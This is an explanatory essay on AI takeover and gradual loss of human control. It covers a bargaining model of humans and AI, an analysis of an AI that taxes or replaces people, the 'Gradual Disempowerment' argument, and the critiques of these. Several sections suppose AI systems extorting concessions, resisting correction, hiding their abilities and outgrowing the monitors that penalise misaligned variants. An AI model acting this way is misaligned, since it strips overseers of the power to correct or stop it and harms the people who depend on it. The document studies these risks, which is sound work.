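In Mohseni's model, humans and AI divide one unit of resources. Here *x* is the share that humans get, and the AI gets 1 − *x*. Human welfare is

$$u_H(x) = 1 - e^{-sx}$$

where *s* is the productivity of resources in human hands. Before AI, humans had all the resources (*x* = 1) at a productivity of 1, which gives a baseline of 1 − *e*⁻¹, or about 0.632. Technology that comes with AI raises *s*, so humans can reach the same welfare with a share of only 1/*s*. If *s* = 10, they need a tenth of the resources. They could give up the other nine tenths and be no worse off than before.

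The AI pursues its own goal. Its capability, *κ*, is how much of that goal it can achieve with one unit of resources. The outcome also depends on five other quantities.

| Quantity | Meaning |
|---|---|
| Independence (*θ*) | The fraction of its productivity that the AI keeps without human labour, institutions and infrastructure, from 0 to 1 |
| Cost of failure for humans | The fraction of their pre-AI welfare that humans lose if there is no agreement |
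| Cost of failure for the AI (*γ*) | The output the AI loses if there is no agreement, as a fraction of the most it could produce |
| Bargaining power | Advantages such as patience, speed and the ability to commit, which help a side claim more of the gains from a deal |
| Care (*α*) | The weight the AI gives to human welfare relative to its own goal, from 0 to 1; Mohseni also calls this alignment |

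If humans and an AI fail to reach a deal, war doesn't necessarily follow. An AI can also reduce what people would have without a deal by outbidding them for land and energy.

Mohseni borrows the word "mutualism" from biology for a relationship that leaves both sides better off than they would be without each other. The model tests the hope that mutual need would keep humans above their baseline even if the AI did not care about them.

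### What humans can earn while the AI needs them

Without humans, an AI that does not care about them (*α* = 0) would have all the resources but only a fraction *θ* of its productivity, so it would produce *θκ*. With their help, it produces (1 − *x*)*κ*, where *x* is the share humans get. It therefore gains from a deal only if *x* is less than 1 − *θ*.

When *s* = 10, humans need more than 10 percent of the resources to beat their baseline, so both sides can gain only if *θ* is below 0.9. An AI that keeps 60 percent of its productivity without humans could give them up to 40 percent of the resources and still benefit. One that keeps 95 percent would give them at most 5 percent, enough for about three fifths of their pre-AI welfare.

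An AI's capability doesn't affect whether this condition holds, because a more capable AI produces more both with humans and without them. Exchange could therefore continue despite a very large gap in ability if the AI still needed something from people, but it would end if the AI needed nothing, even if the AI were much less capable.

The usual economic objection is comparative advantage. Suppose an AI can earn \$1,000 from an hour of chip design or \$20 from an hour of bookkeeping, and a person takes two hours to do the same bookkeeping. The AI is better at both jobs, but it earns the most by designing chips and paying the person up to \$20 to do the bookkeeping. By this reasoning, people would still have work even if AI could do everything better.

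The person in this example earns at most \$10 an hour, which may not buy enough food if AI systems have bid up the price of land and energy. Econlib's *AI and Comparative Advantage* notes that the theory of comparative advantage shows that both parties gain from trade, but not how they divide the gains. Barnett (2025) argues in *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level* that wages could fall below what people need to survive. Dillon argues in *On Comparative Advantage & AGI* that comparative advantage alone does not guarantee that people will flourish.

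In the model, comparative advantage means that *θ* is below 1. But humans stay above their baseline only if their contribution is also worth more than the resources they need, so 1 − *θ* must exceed 0.1. *Why comparative advantage does not help horses* quotes the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky making this point about the European settlement of the Americas. Native Americans' labour was not necessarily worth more to Europeans than the land they lived on, so the gains from trade gave Europeans no reason to leave them the land. Horses and mules could still pull carts after tractors and motor vehicles arrived, but Mohseni notes that the United States lost most of these animals.

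*AGI will not make labor worthless* defends the optimistic view by arguing that people will keep inventing ways to work profitably alongside automated production, and that they control the wealth automation will create. If the prediction about work is right, *θ* may stay low enough for exchange to continue. The argument about wealth is weaker here, because a bargain with a stronger AI would put human ownership at stake.

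Humans can also hold on to resources by threatening to impose costs. Mohseni shows that an uncaring AI would agree to leave humans above their baseline only if

$$x_h < 1 - \theta + \gamma$$

where *x*ₕ is the share they need, here 0.1. Suppose the AI is fully independent and humans could destroy 5 units of its output. If its capability is 10, this is half of what it could produce, and it would give up as much as half the resources to avoid the damage. At a capability of 100, the same damage is only 5 percent of its output, so humans could get no more than 5 percent of the resources. Their ability to do harm has stayed the same, but it has become too small to protect their baseline.

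### What humans actually get, and which humans get it

Humans and an AI may settle on a deal that leaves humans worse off than before AI, even when another deal would benefit both sides. Suppose an AI depends completely on humans, who need 5 percent of the resources to keep working and maintain their institutions. If talks fail, humans lose half of their pre-AI welfare of 0.632, which leaves them with 0.316. The AI would still gain from a deal that gave humans nearly everything, but if it has almost all the bargaining power, it gives them only the 5 percent. Their welfare is then 0.393, well below the pre-AI level, but they accept because refusing would leave them with less.

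Mohseni also solved the model for 16,384 combinations of its parameters. In 62 percent of them, there was a deal that would benefit both sides even if the AI did not care about humans, but bargaining produced such a deal in only 37 percent. The difference is due to the AI's bargaining power. These percentages depend on the parameter ranges Mohseni chose, so they are not probabilities.

In one illustrative path, the AI's capability, independence and bargaining power rise together, while failed talks become more harmful to humans. Humans fall below their baseline when the AI can produce only about a third of its full output without them. A better deal remains possible until it can produce about two thirds. On this path, waiting until AI is self-sufficient to worry about the terms would be far too late.

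Competition among AI systems for human partners would improve the terms for humans, but it could raise their share to at most 1 − *θ*, the full value of what they contribute. At *θ* = 0.95, this is only 5 percent. Copies of one model, or systems run by one developer, might bargain as a single party instead of bidding against each other.

Humans also compete with each other. Even if an AI badly needs electricity, when several similar countries can supply it, each has a reason to undercut the others until the supplier gets only its disagreement payoff (what it would get without a deal). Humans would keep their leverage only if the suppliers acted as a coalition or the AI depended on something that only one group controlled.

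Mohseni calculates the case where 5 percent of the population controls such a chokepoint, for example the computing supply chain. With *s* = 10 and an AI capability of 100, this elite needs no care from the AI until the AI's independence exceeds 0.92. Everyone else needs care of 0.81 when independence is 0.5, and 0.96 when it is 0.9. The size of the gap depends on the assumption that everyone else has less bargaining power and would lose more if talks failed. If they had the elite's advantages, they would need no care at an independence of 0.5.

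Governing AI through control of chips could preserve human leverage without protecting most humans. Mohseni compares this with states that rely little on taxing their citizens and tend to be less accountable to them. A settlement could raise average human welfare above the baseline while leaving most people below it.

### An AI that taxes people instead of robbing them

Thompson's *Some economics of artificial super intelligence* (2025) reaches a more hopeful conclusion about an AI that wants resources and gives no weight to human welfare. Whether such an AI would take less than everything depends on what humans can still do.

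If governments can punish theft, the AI trades rather than steals as long as it believes they will punish it. They have reason to do so only when punishing the AI would leave them better off than tolerating the theft. If the AI is too strong to punish but has rivals of equal strength, people can move to a rival's territory, so an AI that wants them to stay has to limit what it takes.

People who can neither punish the AI nor leave are protected only by the fact that they will produce less if it takes too much. Suppose the AI could steal 10 units now, after which discouraged people would produce only 2 units per period for it to take. It could instead tax them 6 units in every period. If it gives each period 90 percent as much weight as the one before, the tax is worth 60 units to it and theft is worth 28. Here it prefers the tax as long as it gives each period at least half as much weight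 as the one before. Thompson expects AI to be patient because it has no natural lifespan.

An AI with only one chance to take something would steal whatever it found. People could respond by producing just enough to live on unless the AI paid them in advance. If trade is worth 5 to the AI and ignoring humans is worth 3, it pays in advance as long as it values later goods at 60 percent or more of present ones. Thompson says human welfare worsens at each step from punishment to this last case, but in the model's payoffs, people do as well when the AI pays them in advance as they would in ordinary trade.

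Thompson concludes that an AI would take everything only if punishment, escape and patience all failed to restrain it. This is compatible with Mohseni's result, because leaving people something is a much lower standard than leaving them as well off as before. Thompson extends the argument to slavery, where a patient AI would provide healthcare and education if these raised output, though few people would regard that as a good outcome.

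The argument also depends on humans remaining the best source of what the AI takes. Thompson supports this with comparative advantage, but the AI in the model cannot choose to replace humans. Suppose it could clear people off the land and get 8 units per period by using machines there instead. At the same 90 percent weight, this is worth 80 units, compared with 60 from the tax, so the AI would use up to 20 units to replace them. Here patience hurts humans, because a more patient AI gives more weight to the long-term gains from replacing them.

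Thompson suggests that humans could pay a self-sufficient AI to stop causing pollution or other harm. But it is hard to see what they could pay with if the AI wanted nothing they had.

### When the AI no longer needs humans

Once an AI no longer depends on humans at all and they can do nothing to make it worse off, an AI that doesn't care about them loses output with every unit of resources it leaves them. Humans can then stay above their baseline only if the AI cares about them. Mohseni calculates how much it would have to care.

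With *s* = 10, restoring the baseline takes a tenth of the resources. If the AI's capability is 10, it sacrifices 10 × 0.1 = 1 unit of its own goal and raises human welfare from 0 to 0.632. The AI gives its goal a weight of 1 − *α* and human welfare a weight of *α*, so it gains from leaving them this share only if 0.632*α* is greater than 1 − *α*. This requires *α* to be above 0.61. In general, the lower bound is

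$$\alpha^* \geq \frac{\kappa x_h}{\kappa x_h + b_H}$$

where *b*ₕ is the baseline of 0.632. The bound holds whatever rule the two sides use to divide the gains. An AI with all the bargaining power needs to care somewhat more, because it stops giving as soon as the next unit is worth more to it than to humans.

| AI capability | Lower bound on care under any bargain | Care required if the AI has all the bargaining power |
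|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.61 | 0.73 |
| 100 | 0.94 | 0.96 |
| 1,000 | 0.994 | 0.996 |

These figures depend on the units chosen for the two payoffs, so no developer could use 0.94 as a target. If human welfare ran from 0 to 10 instead of 0 to 1, the lower bounds at capabilities of 10 and 100 would be 0.14 and 0.61. Whatever the units, the requirement approaches 1, or perfect alignment, as capability grows without limit and everything else stays the same.

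The AI must also care about the right thing. Training may teach it to care about a measurable proxy, such as reported satisfaction, that only partly tracks human welfare. If an AI has a care level of 0.95 but half of its proxy's weight is on something it cannot affect, it bargains as if its care level were about 0.90. In the example with a capability of 100, this AI would appear to meet the lower bound but would fall short of it.

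### Whether humans would be cheap to keep

Economic growth could greatly reduce the share of resources needed to keep humans alive. If human productivity rises as fast as the AI's capability, that share shrinks as quickly as the AI's use for resources grows. An AI with all the bargaining power then needs care of 0.73, whether productivity and capability are both at 10 or both at 100. This is a serious objection to the claim that humans would need near-perfect alignment. But growth does not help against an AI with no care at all, since even a very small gift would take some resources from it. Mohseni adds that people need land, food and energy, and that technology can reduce these needs only up to a point.

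An AI might also leave humans alone. If it can get all it wants without taking anything of theirs, humans keep their baseline even if talks fail. Mohseni accepts this. The argument that humans end up worse off applies only if the AI wants some of what they have.

In the discussion below *Consider granting AIs freedom* (2024), Barnett argues that peace is likely in this situation because, although humans become easier to harm as they lose influence, others also have less reason to harm them, much as hunter-gatherers pose no obstacle to most people's plans today. People destroy wild animals' habitats even though the animals pose no obstacle either. Barnett thinks humans would fare better than animals because they can negotiate and might enhance their own abilities. AI systems might also adopt norms that protect weaker agents, since each of them could become weaker than its successors.

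*Can the AI be satisfied to the point where it just leaves us alone?*, a supplement to the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, argues that being unimportant to an AI would do little to protect humans. Humans don't hate chimpanzees, but have endangered them in pursuit of land and wood. An AI would not have to choose between Earth and the rest of the universe, and its expansion would begin on Earth.

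Barnett also accepts that AI systems might extort concessions from people, but doubts that this would leave people worse off than if AI had never existed, because AI would create so much new wealth. People might still get a comfortable retirement. A critic in the same discussion replies that the terms would keep getting worse as war became less damaging to AI systems and humans had less to offer. The final "negotiated solution" might be a painless death in return for not resisting. New wealth also might not reach the people who lost out. In the river village example, the dam might produce electricity worth far more than the lost water, but the company would not have to share it with the villagers.

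Mohseni agrees with Barnett that an AI with a bounded goal, one that it can fully achieve with limited resources, would have little reason to harm people who wanted only consumption. But people may also value the ability to correct the AI, and the AI has a reason to resist correction even if its goal is bounded. The more often humans would use full control to correct the AI, the more it must care about them to accept that control. Suppose control makes up half of human welfare, no amount of consumption could make up for losing it entirely, and the AI expects to achieve its goal completely. If humans with full control would correct the AI half the time, its level of care must be at least 0.5 for it to accept that control. If they would correct it 90 percent of the time, the minimum rises to 0.64.

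A generous AI with modest goals could leave people rich but unable to correct, stop or replace it. A forecast that considered only consumption would miss this loss of control.

### Stopping before the terms get worse

Humans who foresee worse terms could halt AI development while they still can. In a two-period version of the model, they compare the deal they have now with the deal they expect once AI is more capable. They halt if the later deal would leave them worse off, even when some other division would have made both sides better off than halting. The same commitment problem can cause preventive wars.

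Mohseni works through an example in which the AI's capability rises from 2 to 100. If the AI has no care for humans, they forgo a mutually beneficial future in 65 percent of the combinations of independence and bargaining power that the AI might later have. At a care of 0.8, the figure rises to 86 percent, because the AI is already so generous in the first period that humans have more to lose by continuing. Its care must be about 0.995 or higher for humans to always continue.

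A binding commitment would avoid the problem and require less care, but it would have to constrain an AI that might later outthink whoever enforces it, and the two sides would have to bargain over its terms. Mohseni therefore recommends building commitment devices while humans can still halt the transition. Humans also need to know when to halt it, which is difficult if capable AI systems hide their abilities.

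### Competition among AI variants

Even an AI that cares enough about humans might not last, because people copy some AI systems more than others. Mohseni considers variants that grow in proportion to the resources they keep. If aligned variants leave 10 percent of their resources to humans and misaligned ones leave nothing, the misaligned variants grow faster unless something penalises them, such as a regulator, a developer who retires them or customers who stop buying them.

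For aligned variants to survive, the expected penalty on misaligned variants must be at least as large as the share that aligned variants give away. Suppose a misaligned variant loses half its resources when caught. If aligned variants leave humans 10 percent, monitors have to catch at least 20 percent of misaligned variants. If they leave humans 30 percent, monitors have to catch at least 60 percent.

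If the monitors are AI systems from the same population, enforcement weakens as misaligned variants spread. Suppose the gift is 10 percent, monitors would catch 80 percent of misaligned variants when these are very rare, and those caught lose half their resources. Misaligned variants then die out if they make up less than three quarters of the population and take over if they make up more. If monitors would catch only 25 percent, the threshold falls to one fifth.

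Without penalties, one well-aligned AI would not be enough to protect humans. Every AI that cares about people benefits when another AI supports them, so each would prefer that others provide the support. AIs that support people also grow more slowly than those that don't. Mohseni proves that if just one AI with resources cares too little, the human share eventually falls to the baseline share or below.

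How much this matters depends on what developers and customers reward. They currently choose which systems to copy, so the process is closer to breeding domestic animals than to natural selection. Such breeding protects humans if they can recognise a misaligned system and are willing to give it up, but endangers them if the systems that keep the most resources for themselves are also the most profitable.

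### Whether laws could hold the settlement together

Many people would expect institutions, not the goodwill of AI, to protect human living standards. If AI remains a tool that never pursues its own goals, the other party in the bargain is the group of people who control it, and *α* is how much they care about everyone else.

Alternatively, AI systems might pursue their own goals but obey laws that protect human property. The economist Robin Hanson has argued that people could then live on income from what they own. Mohseni replies that laws restrain a strong party only while it would lose more than it gained by breaking them. Goldstein and the legal scholar Peter Salib propose giving AI systems property and contract rights, but these rights support trade only while AI systems still value trade with humans. After humans had lost their leverage, a law would bind an AI only if another AI enforced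 it or the AI's own design made it comply. Either way, humans would again depend on an AI's alignment.

Barnett suggests that AI systems that expect to become weak might enforce norms protecting the weak out of self-interest. Humans could then benefit even if the systems didn't care about them. But the systems could also agree on a rule that protected older AI models and excluded humans. They would have little selfish reason to include humans unless the narrower rule was harder to agree on or enforce.

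### What the model proves and what it assumes

Some of Mohseni's results follow from the definitions and are hard to dispute. Humans cannot count on more than their disagreement point, which is what they would get if talks failed. An AI that does not need, fear or care about humans has no reason to support them. Other things equal, the human share never rises when the AI becomes more independent, gains bargaining power or becomes able to make failed talks worse for humans.

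The prediction that humans will lose out as AI advances requires further assumptions. Mohseni assumes without proof that more capable AI will depend less on humans and that the losses humans can inflict will shrink relative to AI's output. AI would stop depending on humans if it could do all their work and robots could build and run the supply chain for computing. But new tasks for people might keep appearing, as they have after earlier waves of automation. The model can be used to work out what would happen in either case, but not to predict which case will occur.

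The claim that humans would need near-perfect alignment also assumes that AI goals are insatiable. By this, Mohseni means that an extra unit of resources becomes more and more valuable to the AI, without limit, compared with its value to humans. Among parameter combinations with high independence, high AI bargaining power and large losses for humans from failure, the median requirement for care is 0.98 if the value of the AI's goal grows with its capability. If that value does not grow, the median is 0.51 and none of the combinations requires near-perfect alignment.

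The supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* argues that complex goals will almost always be insatiable, because a single unsatisfied preference is enough. An AI that wanted only to paint one car red could spend the rest of the universe's resources on making sure it was red and stayed red. This shows that the AI would always have some use for more resources, but not that the use would be important to it. Even a trivial use would be reason enough for an AI that didn't care about humans at all to take everything. But an AI that cared about them a little might still leave them a tenth of Earth's resources if taking that tenth would only make it slightly more certain about the car.

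Some unintended preferences may also take few resources to satisfy, as Redwood Research's *The case for satiating cheaply-satisfied AI preferences* argues. Developers could try to train AI to want extra resources less and less as it gets more. *Risk-Averse AIs* (2026) proposes this, with the example of an AI that prefers a certain \$40 to a half chance of \$100. Such an AI might accept a small, safe payment instead of gambling on a takeover. Diminishing returns would not necessarily refute Mohseni's assumption, though, because even the AI's least valuable use of resources could become more valuable as it grew more capable. *Risk-Averse AIs* also acknowledges that the approach would not work on an AI that was nearly certain to win.

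## Tracing a gradual loss of control in which nobody bargains

Humans could also lose control to AI systems that make no demands. The country that couldn't take back its pensions policy had nobody to bargain with, because its banks, hospitals and ministries had each handed over decisions for their own reasons. *Gradual Disempowerment*, a January 2025 paper by Jan Kulveit, Raymond Douglas and four co-authors, makes an influential argument that this could happen. The argument doesn't rely on a sudden jump in what AI can do, and it would still apply if every AI system followed its owner's instructions.

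### Why institutions serve people

The argument starts from the claim that economies, cultures and states mostly give people what they want, although nothing guarantees this. For example, a person in a rich country can reliably buy a cup of coffee. Farmers, drivers and baristas supply it because they earn money that way, and the customer can afford it because she earns money from other useful work. In the United States, consumer spending makes up about 70 percent of national output, and labour's share of output has stayed around 60 percent for more than a century.

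According to Kulveit and colleagues, people influence these systems both deliberately, through actions such as voting, striking or boycotting a company, and without intending to. Institutions run on human labour and thought, so those that treat people badly enough lose the workers, taxpayers and soldiers they need. This dependence is easy to overlook because nobody has ever seen a society without it. Even the cruellest regimes needed people to staff them, and they eventually collapsed if they failed to support basic human needs.

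AI would weaken both kinds of influence by doing people's work. A strike costs an employer little if machines can do the strikers' jobs, and people without wages have no spending to withhold. Institutions also reward some things that harm people, such as addictive entertainment, and AI systems may become better than people at earning those rewards. Because economies, cultures and states depend on each other, a problem in one can spread to the others. If all of them stopped serving people, humans would lose their influence and might eventually be unable to feed themselves.

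The claim about dependence needs the most defending. Democracies support pensioners and severely disabled people without using their labour, which suggests that votes and sympathy can be enough to protect people. But in these societies working people pay much of the tax, and they expect to grow old themselves. Nobody knows how well votes and sympathy would protect people if hardly anyone's labour were useful.

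### How the economy, culture and the state could drift

Earlier machines took over narrow tasks such as weaving or arithmetic, and people moved on to more complex work. A calculator still needs someone who knows what to calculate. AI may replace that person too, and Kulveit and colleagues give several reasons why firms would let it. Firms that delegate more to AI will make decisions faster than their competitors. A human expert takes years to train, whereas a firm can copy an AI system for the price of the computing power. Firms that employ people must also follow rules on minimum wages, safety and payroll taxes that have few equivalents for AI.

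AI can begin to displace workers before it is ready to do their jobs. If students expect AI to take over accountancy, fewer will study it, and firms will hire fewer trainees. The resulting shortage gives firms another reason to use AI. As wages shrink, people spend less, so human needs have less influence on what is produced, and AI-run firms increasingly produce for each other.

This process might look like good news for a while. In a simplified model that Kulveit and colleagues include, wages rise as AI takes over more tasks, then collapse before AI can do all of them. Rising wages would therefore not refute the argument.

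Kulveit and colleagues treat beliefs, habits and works of art as cultural variants that compete to spread. Until now these have needed people to carry them, so a belief that destroyed its community usually died out with it. AI systems weaken this limit because they can write, recommend and respond to content themselves. Their example is Sydney, a moody and sometimes hostile character that emerged in Microsoft's Bing chatbot in early 2023. Users posted their conversations with it, newspapers wrote about it, and both became training data for later models. A few lines of prompting could then produce similar behaviour in a model from another company. Sydney did little harm, but it spread partly because machines could easily reproduce it.

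AI may also change culture faster than people can adapt. Societies took decades to learn about the dangers of spam, online radicalisation and addictive social media, and AI could produce subtler versions of all three. But culture is the hardest of the three cases to assess because, as the paper acknowledges, it shapes what people want, so it's difficult to say when it has stopped serving them.

States have depended on people for taxes, administration and military service. The need for educated workers and motivated soldiers gave governments a reason to build schools and extend political rights. Governments also had to avoid antagonising their own police and soldiers, who could refuse orders or stand aside during a revolt. Automated forces would remove that restraint. AI could also draft and interpret laws so complex that citizens would need AI to understand them. Governments have strong incentives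 to allow all this, since AI officials would probably be cheap and consistent, and states that refuse to use them may fall behind their rivals.

### How drift in one system spreads to the others

People usually expect these systems to correct each other, as when governments regulate markets and public opinion restrains governments. Kulveit and colleagues argue that the same connections can also spread harm. The tobacco industry, for example, spent decades using its wealth to influence both policy and public attitudes.

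One feedback loop connects the economy and the state. A company replaces its staff with AI, earns more and spends some of the profit on lobbying against restrictions. Looser rules let it replace more staff, and its lobbying budget grows again.

Another path runs through culture. Companies that invest heavily in advanced AI own most of the largest social media sites. If one of them sells AI companions and millions of users become attached to them, politicians who restrict the product risk losing votes. The company can then earn more and build more appealing companions. Some people already campaign to reduce the stigma of romantic relationships with AI.

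Trying to repair one system can also put more strain on another. A government could protect citizens from manipulative AI content by regulating what they see, but this would give it more power over public opinion. Giving citizens more direct control of the government might prevent it from abusing this power, but would leave policy more exposed to manipulated opinion.

All of these loops could also run in reverse. Voters who distrust AI might elect a government that restricts it, which would reduce the companies' profits and their lobbying. Because the connections don't favour either direction, the argument depends on the claim that companies, governments and individuals will all have stronger reasons to use more AI than to resist it.

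### A state that no longer lives on wages

Taxation shows how the process could work step by step. Suppose a country taxes wages at 30 percent and profits at 15 percent. AI then triples national output but halves total wages, and the tax rates stay the same.

| | Before AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|
| National output | 100 | 300 |
| Wages | 60 | 30 |
| Profits | 40 | 270 |
| Tax from wages | 18 | 9 |
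| Tax from profits | 6 | 40.5 |
| Total tax revenue | 24 | 49.5 |
| Share of revenue from wages | 75% | 18% |

The government now has twice as much money, and its priorities begin to change. Suppose a school programme costs 0.5 and raises wages by 5 percent. Before AI, it brought in 0.9 in extra tax, more than it cost. Now it brings in only 0.45. Suppose spending the same 0.5 on power stations for data centres raises profits by 5 percent. That now brings in about 2.0 in extra revenue, compared with 0.3 before. A finance ministry that wanted only to balance its budget would once have chosen the schools but would now choose the power stations.

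Citizens also have less leverage. Before AI, a strike by half of all workers would have cost the government at least 9 of its 24 units of revenue, or more than a third. The same strike would now cost it 4.5 of 49.5 units, or about 9 percent, so ministers can ignore demands that would once have brought down a government.

The government then automates much of its police force, perhaps because doing so reduces crime. Protesters no longer face officers who might sympathise with them, and surveillance systems may identify the organisers before a march begins. Elections continue, but members of parliament rely on AI to explain the law, recommend changes and draft them. If they try to reverse course, they have to confront the companies that provide 82 percent of public revenue.

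Oil states, which rely little on taxing their citizens, provide some evidence for the early steps. Research that Kulveit and colleagues cite suggests that such states are often less accountable because citizens who pay little tax take less part in politics, and because governments can use oil money to keep elites and the army loyal. In South Korea and Taiwan, by contrast, autocratic governments invested in education because they needed skilled workers, and this helped both countries become democracies about two generations later.

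Norway has remained a democracy despite its oil wealth, so this kind of income doesn't always make a government unaccountable. Norway already had strong democratic institutions when it found oil, as many countries do now that AI is arriving. But the comparison may understate the danger, because even the richest oil state needs human soldiers and officials.

### Whether redistribution or ownership would stop it

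In the example, the government could afford to compensate its citizens. Their wages after tax have fallen from 42 to 21, while government revenue has risen by 25.5. The government could replace all the lost income without raising any tax rate and still have 4.5 more than before. Voters would have an obvious reason to demand this, and they can still do so through elections.

Redistribution would prevent poverty for as long as it lasted, but it wouldn't restore the influence that people had as taxpayers. Before AI, taxes on their wages provided three quarters of the state's revenue. With redistribution, they depend on the state for half of their income and have little they can withhold from it. Kulveit and colleagues describe this as shifting the burden from the economy to the state, which becomes more important to people while depending on them less.

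Paying people to work might preserve more of their influence. *1m+ missing jobs* (Irwin and Brown, 2026) reports a proposal by Gene Sperling, an adviser to three US presidents, to use the gains from AI to create jobs in caregiving, education and public services. Nurses and teachers in these jobs could still strike, even if the government no longer needed their taxes.

Owning capital would give people an income that doesn't depend on the government's generosity. Shareholders can also elect directors, which gives them a say in what companies do. Kulveit and colleagues cite Beren Millidge's reply that ownership doesn't preserve power when growth is fast. England's landed aristocracy entered the industrial revolution rich and powerful but lost power to entrepreneurs.

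Suppose people own 90 percent of all wealth, and their share grows in value by 5 percent a year. AI-run firms that effectively own themselves hold the other 10 percent, and their wealth grows by 15 percent a year. After 40 years, people are seven times as rich but own only 19 percent of the total.

This calculation assumes that people don't own the fast-growing firms. English landowners fell behind because so much of their wealth was in land, but a modern investor can buy a fund that holds shares in every listed company. If people owned all the AI-run firms through such funds, their share of wealth need not fall. Ownership could protect living standards if most people owned enough and courts still enforced their rights.

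Owning shares does less to protect people's control than their income. Shareholders who receive dividends but can't understand what the AI managers are doing don't have much authority. Voting to replace the managers gives them little control if every available replacement is another AI system they can't evaluate.

### Collapse, entanglement and the price of switching off

*Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) describes a different gradual mechanism, which it calls "accumulative" risk. Many smaller disruptions weaken society until a triggering event causes a collapse from which it can't recover. The paper contrasts this with "decisive" risks, such as a sudden takeover by a superintelligent system. Accumulative risk resembles climate change, in which each emission does little damage but the total can be irreversible.

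Kasirzadeh illustrates this with a scenario set in 2040. Fake videos and personalised propaganda have made public debate nearly impossible. Criminals use hacked household devices to attack power grids, and small laboratories use AI to design dangerous pathogens. Surveillance is nearly everywhere, and automation has eliminated almost 40 percent of the jobs that existed before 2025. Society could perhaps deal with any one of these problems, but together they leave it so fragile that even a modest shock could start a chain of failures.

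In the 2040 scenario, institutions break down, whereas in *Gradual Disempowerment* they may work extremely well without serving people. Power cuts, fraud and unrest would give some warning of an accumulative collapse, but a society on the path that *Gradual Disempowerment* describes might have low crime, fast growth and efficient public services. The 2040 scenario also includes cyberattacks and biological weapons, so a forecaster shouldn't assume that every gradual catastrophe is non-violent.

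Chin (2025), in *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks*, offers the Flash Crash of 6 May 2010 as a precedent for gradual loss of control. One very large sell order and the responses of trading algorithms briefly erased almost \$1 trillion from US share values. The crash took minutes, but it was possible only because traders had spent years automating the market. The example fits Kasirzadeh's account better than Kulveit's. It is reassuring in one respect, since prices recovered within half an hour and regulators could investigate the crash.

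*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) explains why a society might be unable to withdraw from AI even if it wanted to. Competition leads firms to adopt AI, and their operations then move so fast that only more AI can keep up. Systems that began by writing emails end up managing whole supply chains. Eventually people lose the skills to take over again, and markets and infrastructure would collapse without AI. In defence, governments also cede authority to AI, because a country that removed it from its armed forces would be vulnerable to countries that hadn't.

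Hendrycks and colleagues compare this entanglement to a power grid, which no country could switch off without immense harm. People still control their power grids, though, because they can correct faults, set prices and replace one power station at a time. Entanglement by itself therefore removes only one means of control, which is shutting the systems down. It leads to loss of control if people also can't correct running AI systems or replace them bit by bit, for example because nobody understands them well enough.

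### The objection that people would resist

In all these accounts, society offers surprisingly little resistance. *Why do we need social singularity?* (Jedlička, 2026) criticises Kasirzadeh, and Kulveit and colleagues, for this. Both accounts describe feedback that makes the danger worse but none that limits it. In Jedlička's reading, they treat technology as the main force in history and people as onlookers.

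Past labour protests are a reason to expect more opposition. English textile workers known as Luddites broke machines in 1811 and 1812, and farm labourers attacked threshing machines in the Swing Riots of the 1830s. The Writers Guild of America included protection from AI in its demands when Hollywood writers went on strike in 2023. AI threatens the jobs of many highly skilled workers, who may be better at organising than weavers and farmhands were.

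Jedlička expects society to split. People whose jobs depend on AI companies could form a bloc of "AI-loyalists", perhaps joined by people who have grown attached to AI companions. Those who have lost work or independence could form an opposing movement. People who feel they are losing their freedom often try to regain it, so even helpful AI could provoke resistance if it seemed to control people's lives.

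Gradual disempowerment would probably also vary by region rather than follow a single worldwide path. The European Union has strong traditions of market regulation, workers' rights and social security, which could soften the effects of job losses. China's government can restrict how companies use AI and what the public hears about it, while the United States relies more on voluntary measures.

Jedlička also argues that predictions about AI can change what happens. A bank can fail because its customers believe that it will and withdraw their money. A widespread belief that humans are about to lose control of AI could instead lead people to prevent that loss. Jedlička uses the term "social singularity" for the point at which society's reaction to the expected arrival of very advanced AI becomes strong enough to redirect its development.

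*Gradual Disempowerment* contains part of a reply. People can resist effectively only while they have something to withhold or can revolt, and AI would reduce both kinds of power. In the tax example, the same strike cost the government more than a third of its revenue before AI and about a tenth afterwards. Automated police could make protest even harder. So resistance would work best early, when wages may still be rising and few people see a reason to resist.

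Jedlička's examples don't show that resistance would succeed, either. The Luddites and the Swing rioters had little lasting direct effect. Jedlička accepts that governments might suppress an uprising and delay change for decades. He also accepts that events could follow the gradual scenarios for a long time before any revolt. The critique makes a smooth, peaceful loss of control less likely, but some of that probability should move to violent conflict, which humans could also lose.

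### What jobs data and an AI "minister" can show

If the argument is correct, the first steps it describes should already be visible. Researchers at the Burning Glass Institute, which studies the labour market, and the group RAISE US reported in November 2026 that the United States had 1.5 million fewer white-collar jobs than its growth from 2005 to 2019 would predict. According to Irwin and Brown, white-collar employment had fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, while the rest of the economy had added 4.4 million jobs. Employers were mostly hiring fewer people rather than dismissing workers. The researchers caution that higher interest rates and the end of a pandemic hiring boom may explain part of the gap.

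The size of the gap also depends on the baseline. In *Three Million Missing Jobs*, Gad Levanon of the Burning Glass Institute uses the trend from 2015 to 2019, when employment in a group of white-collar industries grew by 1.9 percent a year. Employment in those industries is about 3 million jobs below where that trend would have put it. Neither figure is a count of jobs that AI has replaced.

Evidence about young workers is more relevant to the argument, because if firms stop training beginners, they'll later have fewer experienced people who can check what AI does. In US industries that use AI widely, the share of job postings for entry-level work was 3 to 8 percent below its recent average in the year to June 2026, but it barely changed in the economy as a whole. *Graduating into Disruption* (2026), a working paper from the US Census Bureau, found that initial employment had fallen by 5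 percentage points among new graduates in the subjects most exposed to AI. Their earnings had fallen by 13 percent, partly because more of them had gone into lower-paying industries.

Other data suggest that AI is affecting pay rather than the number of jobs. *The Impact of AI on the U.S. Labor Market* (Edlich and Slok, 2026), a study from the investment firm Apollo, compared 321 occupations from 2015 to 2025. Real wage growth slowed after 2023 in the occupations where people used AI most, but the study detected no effect on employment. The slowdown was greatest among low earners and not significant among the best-paid workers, which doesn't fit easily with the idea that AI mainly replaces highly paid office workers.

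None of these studies measures political influence or who makes decisions. Even if white-collar employment fell sharply, people could move into other work and keep full control of their governments. The fall would be stronger evidence for the argument if labour's share of national income also fell for many years and governments came to depend on revenue from sources other than labour.

AI companies often publicise the share of their code that AI writes, but this measures how much work AI does more than how much authority it has. Staff who choose the goals, understand the results and can stop a project still control their company even if AI writes all its code. They have lost some control if AI writes only half the code but nobody can check that half. Companies hand over more authority when AI also chooses which research to pursue and judges whether it has worked.

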